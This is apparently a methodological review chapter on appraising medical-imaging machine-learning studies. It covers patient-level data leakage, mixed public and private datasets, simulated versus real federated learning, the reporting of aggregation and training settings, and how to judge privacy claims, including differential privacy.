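Suppose a team tests a model on 900 public images and 100 private images from a hospital. The model gets 95% of the public images right and 70% of the private ones. That is 855 + 70 = 925 of 1,000 images, so the team reports an accuracy of 92.5%. The 95% interval, about 91% to 94%, looks precise, but a hospital like the one in the study should expect an accuracy between 60% and 78%.

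Mixing public and private data can also lead a reader to choose the wrong model. A second model that scores 93% on the public images and 80% on the private ones would be much better for the hospital, but it ranks lower because its overall accuracy is only 91.7%. That ranking depends on the team's decision to collect nine public images for each private one.

*Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) has a table of examples of good and bad practice. Heidari and others built a lung-nodule model from three public sources and a local dataset, and the table gives a single accuracy of 99.69%. One of the public sources, LUNA16, took its scans from a collection in another, the Cancer Imaging Archive, so the same scans may have been included twice. For a brain-tumor model by Sheller and others, the table gives a separate Dice score for each source: 0.86 on the public BraTS images,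 0.82 on scans from MD Anderson Cancer Center and 0.77 on scans from Washington University. The separate scores show that the model did worse outside the benchmark.

Mixing public and private data also creates a shortcut if the disease is more common in one source than in another. If most of the diseased images come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from a public archive, a model can score well by recognizing where an image came from rather than signs of disease.

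### Ten studies on one dataset

Public datasets are popular, so many papers test on the same patients. All seven studies of brain-tumor outlining in Shi and colleagues' review used some release of BraTS, and successive releases share many patients. Nine of the ten skin-cancer studies used images from ISIC or HAM10000, and six of the breast-cancer studies used CAMELYON slides.

Ten studies that all test on one dataset are not ten independent tests. If the dataset happens to contain easy cases, all ten results will be too high, and averaging them won't help. With *n* studies and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the studies are worth

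*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. For ten studies with a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. If each study has a standard error of 0.02, the average of all ten has a standard error of 0.018, whereas ten independent studies would bring it down to 0.006.

Studies that use the same public dataset also share its mistakes. In one popular collection of brain scans, 13 images from two patients are labeled "pituitary tumor", although the original source recorded a different kind of tumor. Researchers also read each other's papers and keep what worked, so a field's methods can slowly become tuned to one test set even if no single team does anything wrong.

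Shared data are still useful for comparing methods, since the methods can be tested on the same patients. But this requires studies to use the same split between training and test data, and many teams make their own.

### How test data leak into training

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 research fields and lists eight ways it happens. Recent work on medical images measures how much several of these matter.

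A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighboring slices from one patient look alike. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four neural networks on 3,064 slices from 233 patients, splitting the data in two ways. The first kept all of a patient's slices together. The second assigned slices individually, and 224 of the 233 patients had slices on both sides of a split. The test sets had the same size and mix of tumors under both methods.

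Splitting by image raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. ResNet50's score rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, making its error rate appear less than a third of what it was on unseen patients. Its calibration error also fell from 0.032 to 0.003, so leakage can make a model's confidence scores look trustworthy as well. The best-performing network also changed, but not when the team repeated the experiment with new random splits.

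The effect can be much larger than that. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment on tissue slides in which putting tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated the result by up to 41 points.

Some public datasets cannot be split by patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public set of 1,224 images from 230 patients, an average of 5.3 each, but the archive contains no patient identifiers. The researchers say that a patient-level split is impossible and look for similar images instead.

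LC25000 is a public set of 25,000 images of lung and colon tissue. According to *Robustness Fine-Tuning Deep Learning Model for Cancers Diagnosis*, its creators made all of them by flipping and rotating 1,250 originals before releasing the set, so each original has 20 versions. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, researchers randomly assigned 70% of the lung images to training. On average, the training data would contain about 13 of the 19 other versions of the original behind each test image.

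*EffAtt-LungNet* shows that even a careful team can miss this. The researchers made extra copies of the released images and kept each copy on the same side of the training-test split as its source image. That prevents leakage from their own copies, but not from those the dataset's creators had already made. Four federated studies in Shi and colleagues' review used LC25000, and their best accuracies on lung tissue ranged from 96.5% to 100%. These figures are weak evidence that the models would recognize cancer in a new patient.

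A widely used brain scan dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle combines three older collections, including one called SARTAJ. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 82.9% of SARTAJ is in the merged set. A team that trains on the merged set and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ is therefore mostly testing on its own training images. Removing the overlap left only 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images for an external test. Roberts and colleagues had found the same mistake in 2020, in a paper whose external test set already included both of its training sets.

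Merging causes a second problem, because the scans without tumors came almost entirely from one source. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program only on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, and it told tumor from no tumor with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. A ResNet-50 network that used the images themselves scored 0.967. A high score on this dataset therefore doesn't show whether a model recognizes tumors or the source of the scans. The result doesn't prove that the networks relied on the source, because they work on resized pixels and can't read file properties.

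Preprocessing the data before setting aside a test set can make a model seem to work when there was nothing to learn. Suppose a team has 100 patients and 5,000 measurements on each, none of which is related to the disease. By chance, about 250 of the measurements will differ between ill and healthy patients at the usual 5% level. If the team picks those 250 using all 100 patients and only then sets some patients aside for testing, the chosen measurements will also separate ill from healthy among the test patients, because those patients' data were used to choose them. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) cites a simulation with breast masses in which this kind of leakage strongly inflated the validation result compared with an independent test. Rescaling the images with an average taken from all patients is the same error, but usually does less harm.

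*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) identifies another problem, choosing the model or its decision threshold on the test data. A reviewer can sometimes spot this when a paper doesn't describe a tuning set.

### Why a clean-looking score isn't proof

Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the merged collection's 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training data. When they removed these images and tested nine networks again, average balanced accuracy rose by 0.009. They warn that this does not show the leakage was harmless, because some patients still had images in both the training and test data.

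An audit published the same month suggests that overlap between the training and test images is a simpler explanation. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a simulated quantum circuit didn't improve a tumor classifier, but it checked the data first. The collection's second release, from February 2026, came with a statement that its curator had removed the duplicates. Duong and colleagues found that 1,269 of its 1,600 test images (79%) had an identical or nearly identical image in the training data. Of the 917 test images they could trace to an original with patient identifiers, 915 came from a patient who also appeared in the training data. Only 87 test images had no detected link of either kind.

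The two audits almost certainly examined the same release. Vangala and colleagues give a total of 7,023 images, which matches the first release, but their split of 5,600 and 1,600 matches the second. The audits' counts differ because Vangala and colleagues compared the images as they were, whereas Duong and colleagues also compared them mirrored and rotated, which accounted for about three quarters of the matching pairs. If Duong and colleagues' count is right, at least 809 of the 1,140 images that Vangala and colleagues kept as clean still had a copy in the training data. The score probably held up because most of the leakage remained.

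Duong and colleagues had first grouped only the duplicates that a simpler check could find. When they grouped all the images they could link, including those from the same patient, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. A statement that duplicates were removed therefore means little unless the team describes how it looked for them. A check can also flag images that aren't duplicates. Vangala and colleagues tried a standard image-matching method on a chest X-ray set with no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images because all chest X-rays look roughly alike.

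### What 68 federated cancer studies tested

Shi and colleagues searched for federated studies of cancer imaging published between January 2019 and August 2026. They found 6,361 records and included 68 studies covering eleven kinds of cancer. Their review, published in October 2026, is the most recent to count how such studies obtain their sites and whether they test their models outside those sites.

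| Feature of the study | Studies (of 68) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Divided data artificially among pretend sites | 34 | 50.0% |
| Simulated sites along real institutional lines | 32 | 47.1% |
| Trained across real sites | 6 | 8.8% |
| Had external validation | 12 | 17.6% |

The first three rows add up to 72 because some studies belong in more than one. Of the 68 studies, 62 never trained a model over a real network of hospitals. More than half also protected privacy only by keeping the records local.

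When researchers divide a dataset artificially, they choose how many "hospitals" there are and what data each one holds. Shi and colleagues write that performance improved as the number of participating institutions rose from 50 to 100, and they take this as evidence that federated learning suits large collaborations. But they used the BraTS 2018 dataset, which they elsewhere describe as coming from 13 institutions, so most of the 100 can't have been real hospitals.

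Using more simulated sites can also lower accuracy. For a lung-cancer model called Lung-AttNet, the review's table lists an accuracy of 92% with two or three sites, 82% with four and 67% with six, compared with 91.5% for centralized training. The text mentions only the 92% and concludes that federated learning can match or beat centralized training, although the six-site result was far lower.

Dividing images at random makes federated training look easier than it would be across real hospitals. A patient in the brain-scan data has about 13 slices. If a team divides the slices this way among eight simulated hospitals, a patient's slices will end up at between six and seven of them on average. The simulated hospitals will then be much more alike than real ones.

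The 12 studies with external validation are the most useful for a hospital that wants to adopt a model. Shi and colleagues list results for several, all for federated models:

| Task | Result at participating sites or on internal data | Result on external data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of lung cancer, tissue slides | Accuracy 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | Accuracy 73.9% to 79.5% | 56% to 76% |
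| Outline of the prostate, MRI | Dice 0.895 | 0.889 |
| Melanoma, tissue slides | AUROC 0.86 | 0.91 |

Results on external data fell in some studies and held steady or rose in others, so a reviewer can't adjust internal results by a standard amount. The external thyroid set had only 100 images, so its accuracy of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 83%. In the melanoma study, five German hospitals supplied the training data and a sixth supplied the external test data. The federated model scored lower than the centralized one on the internal test (0.858 against 0.902) but slightly higher on the external test (0.913 against 0.905). The review labels these figures accuracy in its text and AUC in its table, so a reviewer should check the original paper before using them.

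External testing was already uncommon, and not only in federated learning. Of the 61 COVID-19 papers, 12 (20%) had external validation, though 13 claimed it. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* (Ardila, Vivares-Builes and Pineda-Vélez, 2026) cites a review of 45 studies on tooth decay, none of which tested on external data.

Shi and colleagues limited their review to peer-reviewed articles and good conference papers, but they cite at least three of the included studies as preprints. They also don't mention an appraisal tool in their methods section, so their tables list an accuracy of 100% on LC25000 alongside results from prospective hospital data.

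### When a simulation is enough

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated federation unusually frankly. The team started with BUSI, a public dataset from a hospital in Cairo, and added images from other public sources to reach 15,847. BUSI's original release has 780 images, so about 95% of the total came from sources that the paper doesn't name. The team divided the training images among eight simulated hospitals, each with between 847 and 3,247 images and a share of malignant tumors between 14.2% and 38.1%, then varied brightness, contrast and rotation to imitate different scanners.

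The best federated model distinguished normal from abnormal images with 98.52% accuracy. But the data had no patient identifiers, so the team had to split them by image, and it warns that this may have inflated the accuracy. It also says that the results show how the algorithms behave under controlled conditions and are not evidence about real hospitals.

Such a simulation is often better than a real network for comparing algorithms. Researchers can change one thing at a time, such as how unevenly the disease is spread among sites, and repeat the experiment many times. If the data are public, other teams can repeat it too. Most importantly, the researchers can train a centralized model for comparison, which requires holding all the data. Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that law or contracts often forbid pooling data, and their own run between Britain and Thailand had no centralized model.

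Their run also illustrates that a real network doesn't guarantee real patients, because the chest X-rays at both sites were synthetic. Reviewers need to ask about the network and the data separately:

| Network | Data | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend sites, divided by formula | One pool | Breast ultrasound, eight sites | Which algorithm copes better with a known difference |
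| Pretend sites that follow real hospitals | One pool with hospital labels | Lung-cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas | How much real differences between hospitals matter |
| Real sites | Synthetic or benchmark images | Britain and Thailand, chest X-rays | That the software, connections and approvals work |
| Real sites | The hospitals' own patients | Breast density, seven centers | How the model does at those hospitals |

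In the breast-density study by Roth and others, the federated model beat models trained at a single institution by 6.3%. A simulation would not have shown much of the work behind a result like that. Shi and colleagues describe a distributed study of melanoma slides in which single experiments took days because the images were large and some hospitals had slower computers. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that a preprocessing error in their software once fed X-rays to a model sideways, which lowered every score but produced no error message. Faults like this are harder to find when nobody can look at all the images together.

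A hospital that can't pool its data most needs to know whether a federated model is better than one it could train alone, but many simulated studies omit this comparison. Li and colleagues found that only 14 of 34 papers on patient records discussed it, and 11 of those reported some advantage for federated learning. A simulation can also test this, but only if its sites resemble real hospitals in size and patients, which is a good reason to prefer simulations that divide the data by institution.

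### What to record about each dataset

Ardila and colleagues' data form is a good model. For 15 studies of dental imaging, two reviewers independently recorded the data source, the unit of analysis, any evidence that the researchers had prevented leakage, and the change from internal to external performance where a study used the same metric for both. They also distinguished external tests on new patients from tests on another image dataset, at several centers or with different devices. For a review that mixes public and private data, six items are worth a column each:

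| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Release number or download date, with the numbers of images and patients | The merged brain collection had 7,023 images in its first release and 7,200 in its second |
| Access terms | Open download, access on application, or closed | Decides whether anyone else can check the data |
| Source sites | Hospitals, countries and scanners, separately for each diagnosis | A source that supplies only healthy scans gives the answer away |
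| Unit of splitting | Patient, scan, image or tile | Splitting by image added 3 to 5 points in the brain-scan experiment |
| Overlap | Patients or images shared between training and test data, and with other studies in the review, with the method of checking | Two audits of one test set found 29% and 79% |
| Results by source | Raw counts, or the metric and number of patients, for each source | 92.5% overall can mean 70% at the hospital |

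For federated studies, a seventh column should say whether the sites were real.

Papers often leave out whether the data were split by patient or by image, but a reviewer can make a reasonable guess from the numbers of images and patients. If a paper has many more images than patients and reports only that the images were split at random, some patients almost certainly have images in both the training and test sets, and the answer to the leakage question in PROBAST+AI should be "probably no". If the paper gives only the number of images, the reviewer should look up the number of patients in the dataset's original description before answering "no information".

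## What is lost when a federated study does not say how it was trained?

Federated training involves decisions that ordinary training doesn't, such as how long each site trains before it sends back its results and how much weight those results get. If a study leaves these decisions out, a reviewer may know exactly which patients' records each hospital held and still be unable to tell how the model was trained. Two teams that make these decisions differently can end up with noticeably different models, even if they start from the same records and give their method the same name.

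### How the sites' models become one

FedAvg, or federated averaging, normally gives larger sites more weight. If site *k* has *n*ₖ of the federation's *n* training patients, and its model after local training is *w*ₖ, the server computes

new model = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

The server averages each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, separately. Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients, and one parameter has reached 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 at the three of them. Weighting by patients gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.30. Weighting the hospitals equally gives 0.60. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and the server repeats the calculation in every round.

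Teams usually weight each hospital's contribution by its number of patients because that comes closest to training on the pooled records, but it also lets the largest hospital dominate. Equal weighting protects a small hospital whose patients differ from the rest, but it gives a hospital with 500 patients as much influence as one with 8,000.

Linardos, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning for multi-center imaging diagnostics*, tried both standard weights and equal votes on heart scans from 180 people at four centers, with 24 to 70 people each. The task was to tell hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, from a normal heart. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, list an AUROC of 0.731 with the standard weights and 0.768 with equal votes. With only 180 people, each figure is uncertain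 by about 0.07 either way. The difference between them is somewhat more certain because both models were tested on the same people, but it isn't strong evidence that equal votes work better in general.

FedProx takes the same average but adds a penalty for drifting, (μ/2) × (distance from the shared model)², to the error that each site is trying to reduce. Suppose the shared value of a parameter is 0.3 and training on a hospital's data alone would give 1.0. In the simplest case, where the error is ½ × (distance from 1.0)², the hospital returns 0.94 if μ is 0.1 and 0.65 if μ is 1. If μ is 0, FedProx is the same as FedAvg. A reader who knows only that a team used FedProx therefore can't tell how far its training departed from FedAvg.

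Personalized methods give each site its own version of the model. A site may train the shared model a little longer on its own patients, or the sites may share some layers of a network and train the others separately. The resulting score applies to hospitals that can adapt the model in the same way. A hospital with no labeled patients would have to use the shared model, so a paper needs to give that model's score too.

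### The other settings

The number of local epochs, the passes each site makes through its own records in a round, can change the final model no matter how many rounds the sites run. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients. The first hospital's error is lowest when some parameter is 0 and the second's when it is 1, but the second's error rises four times as steeply as the parameter moves away from its best value. The best value for all the patients together is 0.8. If each hospital takes one small step per round, the average settles at 0.8. If each trains until it reaches its own best value, the hospitals return 0 and 1 every round, and the average stays at 0.5.

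Several other settings matter too:

- **Number of sites.** With a fixed number of patients, more sites means fewer patients at each. It also matters whether every site takes part in every round.
- **Differences between sites.** Averaging works best when the sites' data resemble each other. Readers need the number of patients and the number of positive cases at each site, because either can be very uneven.
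- **Rounds and the stopping rule.** Wichmann and colleagues, who trained COVID-19 models across 21 hospitals, plotted the AUROC on separate validation data after each round. Their models settled after about five rounds, so they stopped there. They note that few researchers have explored how to choose this number.
- **Tuning.** The learning rate and the FedProx penalty need different values on different data. In *HIV-PrivFed*, a paper on predicting HIV risk, the researchers list the 13 sites, the 30 rounds, the local epochs for each method and how they chose the learning rate. For one set of neural networks they had used a rate of 0.005 in their first submission. After choosing the rate on validation data, they used 0.2, which is 40 times larger, and they show both.
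- **The baseline.** A federated model will easily match a pooled model that nobody tuned.

*Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* reports its training methods well. The researchers state that each hospital trained for one epoch per round and that they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs on training data. They also released their code. As a final step in the main analysis, they recalibrated the federated model centrally, which required each patient's outcome and predicted risk from every hospital. A reader told only that they used FedAvg would probably assume that only model parameters had to leave the hospitals.

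### What 89 papers left out

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed count of such omissions. They searched Scopus for papers from January 2015 to February 2023 and kept 89 that proposed a new federated method for healthcare. Two reviewers independently screened each paper, and a team of four extracted the data. The table lists how many of the 89 papers reported each detail.

| Detail | Papers | Share |
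|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 82 | 92% |
| When the rounds ended | 79 | 89% |
| How the server combined the sites' updates | 78 | 88% |
| When local training ended | 75 | 84% |
| Starting values of the parameters | 68 | 76% |
| Optimizer (the method for adjusting parameters) | 59 | 66% |
| How much weight each site had | 50 | 56% |
| Preprocessing of the data | 41 | 46% |
| Released code | 10 | 11% |
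| Released trained model | 0 | 0% |

Most teams described the general design, but many left out details that someone would need to repeat it. At least 28 described their aggregation without discussing the sites' weights. Some of those had no weights to discuss, because the server took a plain average or didn't average at all. Of the 50 that discussed weights, 38 weighted sites by the number of patients or samples.

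Another 20 papers used only the phrase "model parameters" for what the sites sent to the server, which could mean the trained weights or the gradients (the corrections to the weights computed during training). Averaging either one gives the same model if every site takes a single plain gradient step per round, but the two are different methods if the sites train for several epochs first.

Missing code matters more in this literature than it might elsewhere, because 83 of the 89 teams wrote their own federated software instead of using a public framework. At least 73 teams therefore used software that outsiders couldn't inspect. Federated software is complicated, and Zhang and colleagues worry that such one-off versions contain errors.

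The counts don't cover papers that applied an existing method unchanged, where reporting may be better or worse. Zhang and colleagues didn't appraise risk of bias, because they were unsure how to apply a tool such as PROBAST fairly to federated studies. The counts are therefore evidence about reporting, not about how well the teams did the work.

The search ended almost four years ago, so the figures may not reflect current practice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, reviewed 107 studies published up to May 2024. Of the teams behind them, 29 (27%) had released code and one had released a trained model. The reviewers couldn't find the number of sites for 27 studies, and only 17 teams gave details of the training and test data at each site.

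Code sharing may well have improved, but we can't tell by how much from the two reviews' figures of 11% and 27%. Comparing the reviews in the same way would also suggest that reporting of starting values fell from 76% to 21%, which is hard to believe. The reviews cover overlapping years, used different rules for including studies, and probably counted differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues counted any mention of preprocessing, such as resizing images, while Li, Xu and colleagues looked for steps that make different hospitals' data agree with one another, which only 12 of the 107 teams described.

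Later reviews don't repeat Zhang's count. Li, Xiang and colleagues covered 22 federated studies of cardiovascular disease from 2022 to 2025 and rated 18 at high risk of bias, partly because the teams hadn't fully reported how they developed their models. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review of 38 studies, is more positive. It lists clear descriptions of the federated design and a suitable aggregation rule among the common strengths. Both findings can be true, since a team can clearly describe a sensible design and still leave out its learning rate.

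### How much the settings can matter

*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, from October 2026, measured the effect of changing these settings. Its models used information from a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in hospital. The researchers simulated two federations from American records. The first treated 12 care units of a single Boston hospital as separate sites, with 475,570 stays and a death rate of 2.35%. The second consisted of 49 separate hospitals, with 99,987 stays and a death rate of about 10%.

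The team compared seven aggregation algorithms, including FedAvg and FedProx, over ten random splits of the patients. They tuned each algorithm's own settings on validation data, ran 50 rounds and kept the model from the round with the best validation score. An algorithm called SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local training step for the pull of that site's unusual data, had the highest AUROC in both federations. The researchers then measured how much other choices changed the AUROC:

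| Choice | 12 care units | 49 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Best instead of worst of the seven algorithms | 0.019 higher | 0.009 higher |
| Including codes that staff assign at discharge | 0.038 higher | Not tested |
| Adding synthetic deaths at each site | 0.051 lower on average (0.012 to 0.074) | About 0.019 lower |
| Reporting the last round instead of the best | FedAvg 0.084 lower, FedProx 0.070 lower, others less than 0.013 lower | Negligible |
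| Default instead of tuned settings | Little change for most algorithms | SCAFFOLD 0.023 lower, little change for most others |

The discharge codes raise the score because they contain information that nobody has on the first day. The researchers measured this effect with a different kind of model trained on pooled records, so it isn't directly comparable with the rest of the table.

Adding synthetic deaths is a common way to balance rare outcomes, but here the synthetic deaths far outnumbered the real ones at the sites. The hospital's discharge lounge had 119 real deaths in its training data, and the method added 34,347 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that the synthetic cases repeated the quirks of the few real ones, which aggregation then spread to the shared model.

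The effect of the stopping rule depended on the federation. Among the care units, FedAvg scored best after about seven rounds, then got steadily worse, and was far below its peak by round 50. Across the 49 hospitals, every algorithm was still improving after 40 rounds. A fixed number of rounds that suits one federation can be badly wrong for another, yet in Zhang and colleagues' review, 69 of the 79 papers that gave a stopping rule used a fixed number.

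The care units are an extreme case because the emergency department held 78.7% of the stays, and so had 78.7% of the weight under FedAvg, while the surgical intensive care unit had less than 0.2%. With the settings in the paper, the emergency department took more than 1,500 training steps per round and the surgical unit took about six. The researchers think the aggregation algorithm matters because one site dominates. That is plausible, but the two federations also differ in death rates and in what counts as a site.

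The paper's title is therefore somewhat too broad. Among the care units, each of the first three choices listed after the algorithm in the table could change AUROC by more than the choice of algorithm did. Across the hospitals, only the synthetic deaths clearly had that large an effect for every algorithm. The effect of the stopping rule also depended on the algorithm, since it hurt FedAvg and FedProx badly and the other five hardly at all.

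The comparison with pooled training also needs care. Across the 49 hospitals, SCAFFOLD's AUROC was 0.819 and the pooled model's was 0.818, but the researchers tried 14 combinations of settings for SCAFFOLD and used one fixed learning rate for the pooled model. They also chose when to stop training each model by a different validation measure, although they recommend using the same rule for every method. FedAvg, which used the same learning rate as the pooled model, scored 0.813. Any loss from federation in this experiment was small, but probably not zero.

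### Why rankings by name mislead

Reviews often group results by algorithm, with one row for FedAvg and another for FedProx. The mortality study is a reason to distrust such tables. Among the care units, FedAvg scored 0.874 at its best round and about 0.790 at its last, against 0.888 for the pooled model. A reviewer would record the loss from federation as 0.014 or almost 0.10, depending only on which round the team published. SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg would similarly grow from 0.012 to more than 0.08.

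An earlier comparison by Dang and colleagues used 20 hospitals from the same database as the 49. They ranked FedAvg and a close variant first and FedProx last, but in the 2026 study FedProx came second and FedAvg third. According to the 2026 paper, Dang and colleagues didn't report their settings and ran each method only once. They also took the federated models from the last round but the pooled model from its best epoch. A review should give more weight to the 2026 ranking because the evidence for it is much better.

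Using the same settings for every algorithm can make a comparison unfair, because the best settings can depend on the algorithm and the data. *Federated Privacy-Preserving Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* compared five algorithms this way, with a FedProx penalty of 0.01. In the mortality study, the best penalty was 0.001 for the care units and 0.1 for the hospitals, and the best learning rate for SCAFFOLD also differed a hundredfold. Among the care units, SCAFFOLD collapsed within three rounds when the researchers combined it with Adam, the optimizer that the other algorithms used. If a team reports a poor result for SCAFFOLD without naming the optimizer, a reviewer can't tell whether the algorithm was unsuitable or badly set up.

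Even the set of sites can change which algorithm performs best. When the researchers added a site that combined the 158 remaining hospitals, FedProx reached 0.819 and SCAFFOLD 0.815. Algorithm names can also be ambiguous. One of the seven algorithms is called FedCluster, a name the researchers point out was already used for an unrelated method.

Small leads in a single experiment add little to a ranking. Makhanov and colleagues ran each of their breast-ultrasound experiments once and warn that differences of one or two percentage points between algorithms may not be significant. The best and worst algorithms in the mortality study differed by about that much. A review could still report that SCAFFOLD did best in one careful comparison of two federations. Counting wins across papers would have missed SCAFFOLD, because none of the nine earlier clinical studies that the mortality team tabulated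 had tested it.

### What a reviewer can still conclude

If a federated study doesn't report its aggregation rule or learning rate, a reviewer can't tell whether another group of hospitals would get a similar result with the same method. The omission doesn't bias the published score if the test was sound.

A claim that federated training matched pooled training is more fragile, because it depends on how the team tuned both models and when it stopped training each one. Comparing the federated model's last round with the pooled model's best epoch probably favors pooling, while tuning only the federated model favors federation. If the paper reports neither detail, a reviewer can't tell which model the comparison favors, and should record the difference but rate the comparison as unclear.

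Some missing settings are recoverable from others:

- **Weights.** If the team says it used standard FedAvg and gives the number of patients at each site, the weights are probably proportional to those numbers. The reviewer should mark this as an assumption.
- **Local training steps.** These equal the local epochs times the number of patients, divided by the batch size.
- **Rounds.** In the breast cancer study with five algorithms, the traffic per round is twice the number of sites times the size of the model, because each site downloads and uploads a full copy. If eight sites exchange a 100-megabyte model and the total traffic is 80 gigabytes, there were 50 rounds. This fails if the team compressed the updates or if some sites skipped rounds.
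- **Stopping.** A plot of performance by round shows whether the last round was also the best one.

The scores can also give clues about preprocessing. In the mortality study, one algorithm trained with synthetic deaths had a respectable AUROC of 0.820, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classified 84% of patients as likely to die. Only 2.9% of those patients did, so its F1 can't have been above 0.06. A high AUROC with a very low F1 suggests that a team may have rebalanced its data without correcting the predicted risks. It could also mean that the model flags almost nobody, but then its sensitivity would be low.

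Code can fill many of the remaining gaps, particularly the optimizer, the default settings and the order of the preprocessing steps. When the training details are lost, the best remedy is the trained model, because other hospitals can test it on their own patients without knowing how the team trained it. Teams may have reasons not to share a model, since it can reveal something about the patients in its training data.

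When no code or model is available, the most useful question to send the authors is probably which round their federated result came from and how they chose it. The choice of round could change the AUROC by 0.08. They may also have chosen it on the test data, as Kerkouche and colleagues did in an earlier study of deaths in 314 hospitals, according to the mortality study's table of previous work. If so, the reviewer should treat the score as biased upwards.

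## What must a paper say before its privacy claim can be judged?

The updates that hospitals exchange during federated training can reveal information about patients, as can a finished model. Zhang and colleagues point out that training adjusts a model's weights to fit particular patients, so the weights can carry private information about them. The risk is likely to be greater at small sites because each patient has more influence on the result. One person supplies a twentieth of an average over 20 people but hardly affects an average over 20,000.

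Keeping records on site is worthwhile, because nobody can lose or misuse a copy that doesn't exist, but it doesn't fully guarantee privacy. Gu, Sabrina and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 papers in *A Review of Privacy Enhancement Methods for Federated Learning in Healthcare Systems* and noted that there is no formal proof that federated learning alone keeps patient information private.

Hospitals also send out more than model weights. FedAvg normally needs each site's number of patients, and central recalibration, as in the Dutch heart-valve study, needs data on individual patients. *HIV-PrivFed* simulated a federation of 13 European cities and scaled the inputs with means and variances from the pooled data. The researchers note that real sites would have to share those figures or compute them securely. Authors should therefore list everything that leaves a site.

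### Who could learn something about a patient

A threat model is a statement of who might try to learn about patients and what those people can see. A federation usually has to consider outsiders on the network, whoever runs the server, the other hospitals, and anyone who receives the finished model. The common protections work against different people:

| Protection | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
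|---|---|---|
| Keeping records local | Anyone who would otherwise have received a copy of the records | Every update, and the finished model |
| Encrypting the channel | Outsiders on the network | Updates, which the server decrypts, and the finished model |
| Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption | The server's operator, as well as outsiders | The combined model |
| Differential privacy | Anyone who sees only what is released after the noise goes in | Anything released before that, and a limited amount about each patient |

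In secure aggregation, hospitals hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose hospital A's update for one parameter is 0.3 and hospital B's is 0.5. They agree on a secret number, 7, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 7.3 and −6.5. It can't work out either update from these, but they add up to the correct total of 0.8. With only two hospitals, each could still find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total, so the method needs more sites.

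Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. It protects the updates from the server only if the server doesn't hold the decryption key, so authors need to state who does. In a diabetes study that Gu and colleagues describe, a third party generated the keys.

Secure aggregation and encryption in transit don't limit what the finished model reveals. *HIV-PrivFed* warns that people often group them with differential privacy, although only differential privacy gives a guarantee about individual records.

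### What ε and δ mean

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. The usual way to apply it to neural networks is DP-SGD. At each training step, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size (clipping), and adds random noise. In a federation, the hospitals can add the noise before they send anything, or the server can add it afterwards if the hospitals trust the server.

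The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Leaving δ aside, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient was in the training data. Seeing the model can raise that probability to at most 73% if ε is 1, and to at most 99.97% if ε is 8.

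These are worst cases, and a model trained with ε = 8 may reveal far less. A high ε therefore means that the mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out a leak, not that the model leaks information.

The other parameter, δ, allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and a badly chosen δ can make the guarantee worthless. For example, a procedure that publishes the full record of one patient chosen at random from 10,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each patient has only that chance of exposure. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, recommend a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records. The example meets that recommendation, which suggests that δ should be much smaller. They found that many researchers use values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but others leave δ out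 or don't justify their choice.

Authors also need to state what counts as one record. If each image is a record, a patient with five images gets weaker protection. An ε of 1 per image can become 5 for that patient, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 148, and δ grows too. Makhanov and colleagues had no patient identifiers for their breast-ultrasound images, so their ε can apply only to single images. Some teams protect a whole site instead, which hides whether a hospital took part but generally requires more noise.

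### How many rounds does ε cover?

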